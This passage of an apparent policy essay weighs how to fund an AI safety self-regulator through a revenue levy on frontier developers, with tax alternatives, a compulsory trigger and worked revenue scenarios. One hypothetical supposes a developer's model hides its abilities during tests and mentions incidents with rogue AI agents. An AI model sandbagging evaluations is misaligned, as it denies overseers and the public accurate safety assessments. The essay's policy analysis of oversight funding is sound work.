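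A body that coordinates delays in releasing models would probably need more protection. Thomas wants Congress to exempt safety coordination from competition law. He suggests that, until it does, the president sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which could also provide an exemption. Either exemption should cover only named safety activities, because a general one would justify Gomez's complaint about a cartel.

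Small firms need an exemption that doesn't sharply raise what they owe when they grow past a threshold. If the levy started at $1bn of revenue and then applied to all of it, a firm that grew from $999m to $1bn would go from owing nothing to owing $1m. If the first $1bn were free for everyone, a firm with revenue of $1.1bn would owe only $100,000. ARI limits its scheme to developers that train at the 10²⁶ level and have spent at least $100m on training in the past year. Thomas, by contrast, wants to include start-ups that build frontier models so that they have a vote on the rules. A levy with a free allowance could give them that vote without much of the cost.

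Foreign developers are harder to charge. Thomas would make them follow the rules without giving them a vote, just as foreign companies that list on American stock exchanges must follow rules they have no vote on. Cloud companies couldn't offer a foreign model unless it had passed testing, and the public would pay to test some openly released models. He admits that determined individuals would still find ways to use untested models.

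Other countries could add to the pressure. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil should together require testing and independent audits before a model can enter their markets. A Chinese developer that earns little in America might care about losing access to all those markets. But each country would have to be willing to go without a popular model, and a country that dropped the requirements would get the model while the others kept up the pressure.

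### Paying with credits and access

Developers may prefer to pay in computing power or free use of their models. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain model credits that will support a new laboratory for AI and biosecurity, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Such credits can cost the developer less than their headline value. If a company sells a credit for £1 but spends 30p providing it, £10m of credits costs the company £3m. A levy fund should therefore count credits at what they cost the developer. It should also limit them to a small part of each payment, because a regulator can't use them to pay its staff or test a rival's model.

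The self-regulator should make access to a developer's own models a condition of membership, because no assessor can work without it. If a company could deduct the value of that access from its levy, the self-regulator would in effect be paying the company for permission to inspect it.

### Paying through taxes

Britain already uses taxes to fund the AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before their release. The October 2026 Budget gave the institute an extra £120m (about $160m), or one and a half times what a 0.1% levy on Anthropic and OpenAI would raise in a year. How the two compare per year depends on how long the £120m has to last. The same Budget included £40m for a new unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

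With tax funding, nobody has to persuade Meta to contribute. But taxpayers pay for risks that the developers create, and the money depends on politicians' priorities. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes an announcement that followed several security incidents. It came two days after governments and companies had shut down websites because AI had found serious flaws in a common programming language. Ministers may provide less money after a few years without such incidents.

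Tax funding also doesn't guarantee access to models. Nguyen and colleagues say that companies now grant this access at their own discretion, one release at a time. A tax-funded institute that published a harsh report could therefore lose access to the next model even if it kept its funding.

Even tax-funded bodies can receive company money. OpenAI gave £5.6m to the institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI act as intended. That is about a fifth of the more than £27m the project has raised, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. This is less worrying than if OpenAI ran the project, since a public body manages the money and outside experts advise on it. A statutory levy paid to such a body would combine the advantages, as Britain has tried to do for gambling harm, but it would also need a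 law on access.

### A scheme that starts voluntary

A levy could begin as a contract between developers and become compulsory if too many of them refused to join or left. The illustrative scheme below assumes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the only frontier developers. It uses annualised third-quarter revenue for Anthropic and OpenAI, and the assumed $25bn for Google.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Total |
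|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | $68bn | $40bn | $25bn | $133bn |
| Levy: 0.1% above the first $1bn | $67m | $39m | $24m | $130m |
| Share of the levy | 52% | 30% | 18% | 100% |
| Deposit on joining | $134m | $78m | $48m | $260m |

The levy starts when two of the three have signed and paid their deposits. If that doesn't happen within six months, the fund returns any deposits. The regulator gets $110m a year, fixed for three years, and the remaining $20m goes to research grants. Outsiders have a majority on the boards of both the fund and the regulator. The fund assigns assessors at random and sends second assessors to repeat some of the tests. The regulator publishes a summary of each result without needing the developer's consent.

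Congress would set the trigger in advance. The levy would become compulsory if the paying companies accounted for less than 90% of frontier AI revenue for a year, or if a member stopped paying or withheld a model from testing. CAISI would check the figures, and the levy would take effect without a further decision. This would avoid the delay seen in Britain, where ministers left their power to impose a gambling levy unused for many years. Companies that had paid all along would continue to pay 0.1%, and the others would pay 0.2%. The fund would then return the deposits, except to a member that had broken the agreement.

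Suppose Google refuses to join. The fund receives $106m, so it stops making research grants and takes $4m from the deposits to pay the regulator. The other two companies have only 81% of the revenue, so after a year the levy becomes compulsory and Google owes $48m a year. Over three years, refusing costs Google $96m, compared with $72m for joining. But if Google thinks there is more than a 25% chance that Congress will repeal the trigger before it takes effect, it will expect refusing to be cheaper. AI companies can afford a lot of lobbying, so this is a weak deterrent. If the penalty rate were raised to 0.3%, the chance of repeal would have to be above 50% for refusing to be cheaper on average.

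Suppose all three have joined and an assessor finds that Anthropic's new model hides its abilities during tests. Anthropic disputes the finding and stops paying. The regulator's income falls to $63m a year, $47m less than it needs, but Anthropic's forfeited deposit covers the gap for nearly three years. Anthropic's departure also makes the levy compulsory, and the company now owes $134m a year instead of $67m. The regulator can therefore publish the finding without worrying much about its budget, even if Anthropic spends two years challenging the law in court.

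The self-regulator can't stop Anthropic from releasing a model, and Anthropic might well go ahead to avoid a costly delay. Changing that would take a law that gave somebody the power to block a release, not just a compulsory levy.

The companies' revenue could fall, even in such a fast-growing industry. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic has returned to an operating loss, and OpenAI's losses are much larger. If all three companies' revenue halved, the levy would raise $63.5m, leaving the regulator $46.5m short. The fund could cover that shortfall from the deposits for more than five years, and the companies would replace the money once their revenue recovered. The fall wouldn't make the levy compulsory, because the trigger depends on the share of the industry that pays, not on how much the levy raises. The companies might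 cut their own safety staff in such a slump, so it would be a bad time for the regulator to lose staff as well.
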